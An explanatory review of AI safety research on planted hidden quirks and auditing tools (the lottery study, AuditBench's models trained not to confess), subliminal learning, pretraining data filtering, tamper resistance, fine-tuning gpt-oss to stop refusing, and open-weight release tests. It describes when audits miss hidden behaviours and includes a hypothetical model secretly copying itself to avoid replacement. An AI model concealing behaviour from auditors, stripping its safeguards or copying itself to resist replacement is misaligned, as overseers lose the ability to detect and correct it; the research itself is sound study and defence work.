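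Each run took about four hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with roughly half an hour on one A100 for ordinary fine-tuning. A university group can manage that, but it also needs the earlier checkpoint, the preference data and the training recipe. Google has not published Gemma's post-training data, so the team could not repeat the process with Gemma. Instead, they added OLMo's preference stage, with the quirk in it, on top of Google's finished model. Only the OLMo version comes close to showing how a quirk might arise during a model's real development.

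The one exception to the finding that integrated models are hard to read may be noise. Integrated DPO had the highest logit lens score for Italian food, at 2.4%, but that score comes from the middle layer, where no Italian-food result rose above the noise, according to the paper's appendix. The integrated runs used a lower learning rate than most of the others, often a quarter as high, so some of the difference in readability may come from the learning rate rather than from spreading the quirk through the original data.

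These results weaken the evidence from earlier successes. Activation oracles were demonstrated on models trained to hide a secret word, and Minder and colleagues' agent scored 91% on narrowly trained models. Both show that the tools can read a quirk planted by narrow fine-tuning. If a quirk of the same strength is much harder to read when it is a small part of ordinary preference training, those successes probably overstate how well the tools would read behaviour that develops naturally.

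### Distilled students and subliminal learning

The researchers also planted quirks by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. For each quirk and starting model they had eight teachers, the seven trained variants and a model that simply had instructions to show the quirk. Each teacher had two students, one trained only on answers to trigger prompts and the other on unrelated answers as well:

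8 teachers × 2 students × 3 quirks × 2 starting models = 96 students

The teacher and student always came from different starting models, to avoid subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different checkpoints.

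A simplified calculation shows why the starting checkpoint matters. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by Δ, and the student has the weights the teacher had before that change. If J is how sensitive the output on some text is to each weight, the teacher's output on that text has shifted by about J · Δ. A small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights along (J · Δ)J, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

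Δ · (J · Δ)J = (J · Δ)² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If Δ is (2, 1) and J is (1, 1), the step is in the direction (3, 3), so both weights rise, as the teacher's did. If the second weight also affects what the model writes about owls, training on numbers can change the student's answers about owls too. If the student starts from different weights, its sensitivities differ from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

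If the teacher and student in the lottery study had shared a starting checkpoint, the student could have copied the teacher's internal changes along with its visible behaviour. With different ones, it presumably had to learn the quirk from what the answers said. Activation oracles found the quirk much less often in these students:

| Models | Quirk identified by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
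| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO teachers | 5.6% |

The last figure is close to what noise alone can produce. At one of OLMo's two layers, the estimated noise reached 6.4% for one pair of quirks.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary quirk data has an unnatural style that leaves its own traces, whereas a teacher expresses the quirk in its usual style. Another possible explanation is that the quirk was diluted, because they didn't select the answers that showed it. If the Italian-food teachers behaved as they had in testing, only about one answer in nine favoured Italian dishes.

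The quirks were fairly easy to identify in students of the instructed teachers, which suggests that distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. But those teachers also showed their quirks on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, so their students had probably learned a broader behaviour.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data, provided that the model still learns the quirk. They trained small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding even 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker. When they added 40,000, no agent could reliably identify even the subject.

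The lottery study also mixed in equal amounts but found no consistent benefit. Across eight comparisons with OLMo, mixing clearly reduced the accuracy of activation oracles in two, clearly increased it in two, and made little difference in the other four.

A difference in design may explain much of this conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed, so mixing could weaken the quirk, as it did most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk fixed, sometimes by training the mixed model on more examples of it. For the OLMo cake model trained with DPO, the mixed variant used about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed one about 2,700. Mixing may hide a quirk partly by weakening it. If so, much of its benefit would disappear when the quirks were equally strong.

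### AuditBench and larger models

The lottery models have only about a billion parameters, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a much larger model in *AuditBench*. They used LoRA to plant 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either transcripts or documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models in all. The gentler method was supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers. The other was KTO, a relative of DPO that also penalises examples of confession.

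An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used another language model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the chat format.

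Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the gentler training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

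Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed its behaviour but did not make the strengths equal across models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Some of that gap may exist because the harder models showed their behaviours more weakly. This doesn't affect comparisons between tools, because all the tools were tested on the same 56 models.

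AuditBench also gives a reason to be cautious about the lottery study's lens scores. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A judge who already knows the quirk will recognise a relevant clue far more easily than an auditor who has to work out what it means, so a lens score of 68.7% does not mean that an auditor has a 68.7% chance of discovering the quirk.

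### Criteria for a realistic model organism

If the training method affects the result this much, researchers need some way to decide which organisms to trust. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing each one with its starting checkpoint on three criteria:

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | How often it appears with the trigger, and how rarely without it |
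| General abilities survive | MMLU for knowledge, MT-Bench for the quality of conversation |
| Output looks natural | Whether a judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart, and whether activation differences reveal the training subject |

They applied the criteria to 19 of the lottery study's OLMo models. Two cake models showed the quirk equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for MMLU, 0.61 for MT-Bench and 0.58 for natural reasoning.

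This complicates the idea that realistic model organisms are harder to read, since damage to a model can also make its quirk harder to detect with the lens. But the correlation of 0.58 is imprecise. If the 19 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.82, and the real uncertainty is wider because the models share only three quirks.

Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. An auditor therefore can't predict from a good score on the criteria whether a model will be easy or hard to read.

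They recommend training with DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, because DPO preserved more of the model's medical accuracy for all three biases. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with those of the starting checkpoint, as Lin and colleagues did to counter the alignment tax. In one model with the age bias, the bias remained as frequent as before when the trained weights had a share of 0.8 in the average, but a share of 0.6 weakened it too much.

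Unlike Minder and colleagues, they advise against adding chat data by default. In all six of their comparisons, mixing it in made the model's reasoning easier to tell from the original's, because the model picked up the style of the added text. With one data set, the share of answers written as bullet lists rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. But their models trained without added data had almost no activation traces to remove. It makes sense to measure the traces first and add unrelated text only if they are strong.

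The criteria treat similarity to the starting checkpoint as a sign of realism. But nobody knows how much a naturally acquired behaviour changes a model, and one that developed over months of training might change it a great deal. Wang and colleagues accept that their measures are only proxies, and that researchers could optimise for them without making organisms more realistic.

### Small models and harmless quirks

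Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a billion parameters is probably too small for sophisticated deception. AuditBench suggests that the training method still matters at 70 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the lottery study's matched comparison at that size. Integrated DPO would also be harder with Llama 3.3, because Meta has not released its post-training data, so the natural next step is to use a larger OLMo.

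Testing on harmless quirks may make the tools look better than they are. A lens can reveal a quirk about cakes, Italian food or submarines by displaying a word from that subject, but deliberately doing badly on a test has no vocabulary of its own. However, behaviour involving planning or concealment might produce distinctive activations that a fixation on submarines does not, and activation oracles might detect those.

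The study also changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to become harder to detect the earlier they enter a model, but they did not test quirks planted in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

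## Training new base models to test the effect of pretraining data

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that has already learned most of what it knows, so they can't show how different pretraining text would have changed the model. Two recent projects, both involving Kyle O'Brien, trained new base models to study this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology from the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about AI behaviour the models trained on.

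### Why the comparison needs matched base models

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. If a model then stops answering questions about a dangerous subject, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The second is usually more likely, because a little more fine-tuning often brings the answers back. To find out how a model behaves if it never learned the subject, researchers have to train a new one without that subject in its pretraining data.

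Published models rarely allow a comparison between filtered and unfiltered pretraining data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. That study trains protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measures how much compute it takes to recover the lost ability.

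Matched models have the same architecture, training settings and number of tokens, and differ only in the data being studied. Small groups can now train them because most of the necessary components are public. O'Brien and colleagues used the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, EleutherAI's training software and DCLM, a public collection of web text. Tice and colleagues, at a small research group in Cambridge, say that because of such releases they did not have to build a training system or collect web pages themselves. They also used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the starting point for their own baseline.

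### What one base model costs

The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the program works out how to change the weights. A *Deep Ignorance* model has 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens:

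6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

O'Brien and colleagues measured training compute of 3.1 × 10²² floating-point operations, or 8.32ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Most of the excess over the standard estimate of 6ND comes from discarding intermediate results to save memory and recomputing them later. One run took 15,632 H100 hours, or about five days on 128 GPUs. The contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000.

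LoRA needs only about 4ND FLOPs because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The table compares pretraining with LoRA on the same model. The second row is a long run from *Deep Ignorance*, and the third assumes 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each, roughly the scale of the emergent misalignment experiments.

| Run | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
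| Pretraining | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1 |
| Long LoRA run | 305 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1/2,700 |
| Short LoRA run | 1.8 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1/460,000 |

The difference in processor time is smaller because the long run used its processors much less efficiently. That run took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 processor-hours, which is 1/460 of the processor time for pretraining. Even so, pretraining takes enough processor time that these studies have few repeated runs.

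### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biological subjects. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, decided which of the flagged documents to remove.

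The "strong" filter skips the third step and removes everything the program flags. The "weak" filter works the same way as the strong one in pretraining but uses the classifier in mid-training, where it removes 4.96% of the documents instead of 9.36%. Even with the classifier in both stages, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strong filter therefore probably discarded a lot of harmless science. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

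The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The second compares the probability the model gives each answer, without showing it the options together.

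| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models score close to that when the program scores each answer separately, but 9 or 10 points above 25% when the prompt includes the options. Some of those extra points may come from clues in the wording of the options, and some from knowledge of ordinary biology.

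The last column averages four general benchmarks. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain comes from LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The LAMBADA score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%, while the other three moved by less than half a point. With one training run per model, the gain could easily be due to chance. The results do show that filtering caused no large loss of general ability.

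### How much further training the filtered models withstood

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard survives. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subjects, in 10,000 steps of 16 passages each. Two runs used LoRA and two updated every weight. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. The test ended at 10,000 steps, so it did not establish exactly where the safeguard fails.

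For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains LoRA adapters to redirect the activations that harmful text produces, so that later layers can't use the information in them. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to the filtered subjects, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The knowledge had presumably survived in the circuit-broken model's weights.

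In earlier work, researchers had generally undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps, and Hossain and colleagues found in TamperBench that every model they tested was vulnerable to some form of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives.

Training steps are a poor unit for this comparison, because a step can contain any number of examples. One of the larger earlier tests that they list used up to 500 steps and up to 128 examples per step:

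- earlier test: 500 × 128 = 64,000 examples at most
- *Deep Ignorance*: 10,000 × 16 = 160,000 examples

The newer test has 20 times as many steps but only 2.5 times as many examples. The learning rate and the quality of the data matter too.

The number of training steps is also a poor measure of the effort or money an attack takes. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

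Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a more informative measure. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and counted how many tokens of medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They tried removing whole documents and filtering individual tokens. In "The farmer disinfected the wound and drove home", a token filter could hide "disinfected the wound" and keep the rest. A milder version leaves the words visible but doesn't train the model to predict them. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on medical text towards a random direction.

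| Method, at 1.8 billion parameters | Tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Removing documents | 1.5 |
| Not training on medical tokens | 3 |
| Hiding medical tokens | 13 |

Removing documents is the closest match to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but here it beats unlearning by only half. The two studies differ in model size, subject, unlearning method and definition of recovery, so they don't directly contradict each other. The size of filtering's advantage depends on how researchers filter and what they count as recovery.

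### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could look up such information, so filtering gives little protection when the dangerous information is easy to find.

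Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made it harder for them to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues remark that someone who can search for a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a weak model answering one question from one abstract, but a stronger model might combine many documents in ways the user could not.

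Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. Other groups have filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without special knowledge, and it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

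### Changing what a model learns about AI

Tice and colleagues directly studied how pretraining data affects behaviour. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI assistant might predict that it should act the same way, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

The study compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a filter removed most text about AI, dropping 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which were replaced with other text. The last two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

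The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic data included thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Base model | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
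| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last two models were trained on the same amount of extra text about AI, so unless the large gap between them is due to chance, it must come from what that text described. Good examples also helped in situations the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate by six points on related questions and not at all on the others. The filter lowered the rate, but it removed neutral text about AI along with the alarming stories, so the result doesn't show that the stories had raised it.

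All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples was more misaligned than the ordinary-data model before post-training, but less misaligned afterward. Tice and colleagues think that seeing bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, a base model's score does not reliably predict how the finished assistant will behave.

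Good examples also worked when they were added after pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. A group with a small budget could therefore study the effect of adding text by continuing to train an existing base model, for about 1/550 of the cost of pretraining. This method can't answer the question in *Deep Ignorance*, because the base model has already learned what the researchers want to leave out.

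In the model given good examples throughout training, the average score on seven ability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45, which Tice and colleagues consider a minor loss. But its scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the decline came from the added text.

### What the questionnaire measures

Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50%. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would also score exactly 50%. The base model trained on ordinary data, which scored 45%, may therefore have had little preference, and so may the model trained on bad examples, which scored 51%. The model trained on good examples scored 9%, which is much harder to get by accident and shows that those examples taught it a definite preference for the aligned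 answer.

That preference may not affect the model's actions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare such tests with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also behave like extraverts. Psychologists check for this property, which they call construct validity. Tests of language models similarly assume that a model's answers about a described situation predict what it does as an agent, when software lets it act through tools.

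Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it could secretly copy itself and answers whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to infer from the email that it was being replaced, think of copying itself and carry out the steps. Because the model receives different information and can do different things in the two cases, a good answer on the questionnaire is weak evidence of how the agent would act. They accept that how far answers predict actions is an open empirical question.

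This objection applies strongly to *Alignment Pretraining*, because its synthetic documents describe situations much like those in the test and may have taught the model which answer an AI assistant is supposed to give. Matching the base models doesn't solve this problem, since the documents could change a model's answers about itself without changing its behavior. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools. Researchers could give a stronger pair of matched models both the questionnaire and a set of agent tasks to see whether scores on the two tests improve together.

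### Whether filtering could work for cyber skills

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology appears in specialised papers, which a filter can remove while leaving most of the training data alone. In cybersecurity, harmful and useful knowledge overlap more. For example, a program might copy a user's input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. To fix this, a programmer has to understand what an overlong input would do, and an attacker can use the same knowledge to exploit the fault. Removing every document that explains it would make the model worse at programming.

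In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Token filtering should help somewhat, since it can cut a dangerous passage out of an otherwise useful document. But Rathi and Radford say filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. Even in their medical experiment, hiding tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology.

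*DETER* (2026) proposes an alternative for cases where a stricter filter would remove too much. The developer pretrains on the data as usual but pauses at regular intervals for a few steps that use documents on the dangerous subject to suppress the unwanted ability. The company Thinking Machines has also worked on separating dangerous capabilities from general ones.

Filtering is likely to protect less against cyber misuse than against biological misuse. A filter might keep a model from memorising detailed accounts of particular attacks, but an agent could look those up online. Filtering also could not remove the ability to read code and find mistakes without making the model worse at programming. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and train the missing material back in for trusted users. An open-weight developer would have to keep the retrained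 version private.

### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. At the largest size, hiding medical tokens left a model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead left it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

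In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, larger models needed fewer tokens, relative to their pretraining compute, to recover what the filter had removed. This was true of every method, although unlearning weakened faster than filtering. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents will miss ten times as many when there is ten times as much training text. Casper and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

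Stricter filters may also reduce a model's ability more as training compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that keep only high-quality text and found that, with enough compute, using no filter works best. That finding concerns general performance, so it doesn't mean that dangerous text is safe to leave in. It does suggest that developers with plenty of compute and little fresh data could lose some performance by discarding harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

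The main uncertainty about alignment pretraining is how much later training its effect would survive. Tice and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, while leading developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning, which might overwrite the effect. However, they cite evidence that tendencies from pretraining become more persistent as models and their training data grow.

A direct test would take a lot of compute. By the 6ND formula, training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens takes 100 times as much compute, or about 1.6 million H100-hours for each version. A small group could more realistically train matched models at several sizes below 7 billion parameters and see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size, though the trend might not continue in larger models.

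## Whether to release weights, and the tests made on gpt-oss and Inkling

Most fine-tuning experiments require a developer to have published a model's weights, and nobody can undo that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI took down the download page. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases.

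### Judging a model as others might retrain it

A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about such use, because the model runs on other people's computers. Those people can also switch off any filter that came with it.

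A model keeps its safety training when its weights are released, but further training can remove it, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. Testing what an ordinary user could do is not enough, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. They also recommend a stricter limit on capabilities for open models, because a capability that is tolerable in a monitored service may be too dangerous to publish.

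Developers also consider a release's marginal risk, which is how much it would add to what people can already get elsewhere. If several public models can already do something harmful, releasing another adds little risk. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on this argument.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by trying to make the most dangerous version of it they could. Developers had usually tested open models by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

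OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. This version complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. The company then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and released none of them.

OpenAI judged the retrained gpt-oss against the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model at that level meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the retrained model with a version of o3 without refusals, because o3 was a closed model it had already rated below High. It also compared the retrained model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

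| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that papers seldom spell out | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

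In four more tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3, which was itself well below the High level.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. On most biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add slightly to biological risk, and say the findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

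The comparison with other open models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain the others. Their worst-case versions would presumably have scored higher, so the real gap was probably smaller than measured. But on the test about failed experiments, even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models, so the release advanced what was publicly available in at least one respect.

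OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but this safeguard had no visible effect. The model did as well on the biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. Halving the text still leaves plenty to learn from, unlike the much stricter filters in *Deep Ignorance*.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

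Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is betting that businesses care less about having the smartest model than one they can make their own. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

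In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes three kinds of test. Its own staff measured dangerous knowledge and whether the models could put it to use, and also tested how they handled harmful requests. Four outside organisations examined Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
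- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. It considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would miss. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

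Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the testers used versions with refusals suppressed. It gives the conclusion for biology and cybersecurity but not the scores. It does give refusal scores, but these are of little use for judging an open model, because they don't reflect whether anyone can remove the safeguards or the developer controls them. On StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, Inkling scored 98.6%, and all nine models in the comparison, open and closed, scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

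### Staged release and removing dangerous skills

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to future models in stages. A small group, such as people who defend computer systems, would first use the model through the company's servers. The public would then get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. A fine-tuning service, whose provider can cut off anyone who misuses the model, is an intermediate step. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step.

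Inkling did not go through these stages, since its weights were available on the day of release. That fits the company's finding of little added risk, but it means Inkling is not evidence that staging works. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a better example of a staged release. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers instead of a choice between open and closed.

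Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but after the last stage the weights are as public as in any other release. Thinking Machines is therefore also studying whether a developer can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence and publish a model with only the general intelligence. It mentions filtering the pretraining data and changing the model after pretraining as possible methods, and regards the question as open. A capable model might infer what the filter removed.

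A newer approach trains selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published version. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale. If it worked in large models, it could reduce the conflict between openness and safety more than staging does, because the released model would have fewer abilities that people could misuse.

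### What each test could rule out

| | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained to find the worst case | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Yes, in a fine-tuning study |
| Main comparison | A closed model rated below High, and three open models | Other open-weight models |
| Deception and sabotage | Not part of the retraining study | Tested, with help from Apollo Research |
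| Conclusion | Below High in both areas, with perhaps a small addition in biology | No material addition to existing risk |

OpenAI's training methods are better than those of almost any attacker, so its result makes it unlikely that anyone could have raised gpt-oss to the High level with the methods of 2025. But such a test shows only how dangerous the testers managed to make the model. Someone may later find a better method and use it on the weights, which will still be available.

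Better software around the model can also make it more dangerous without changing its weights. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster argues that much of the danger lies in the programs that let a model run code and use files. Written questions about biology are also only a rough substitute for laboratory work.

The Inkling assessment covered more kinds of harm, but its main conclusion can only rule out that Inkling is much more dangerous than the other open models. If those are already too dangerous, Inkling could be too. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this kind of finding is "important but not sufficient".

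Relative tests have another weakness, which is that each release raises the standard for the next. Suppose developers treat a gain of up to 2 points over the best open model as immaterial. After ten releases, the best score could be

10 × 2 = 20 points

higher, although every release passed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Tse and colleagues note, warns that small increases in risk can add up in this way. A fixed limit such as High would eventually stop the process, provided that developers keep to it.

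### The evidence for publishing weights

Publishing weights has helped safety research. By studying open models, researchers discovered that refusals depend heavily on a single direction in the activations. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model.

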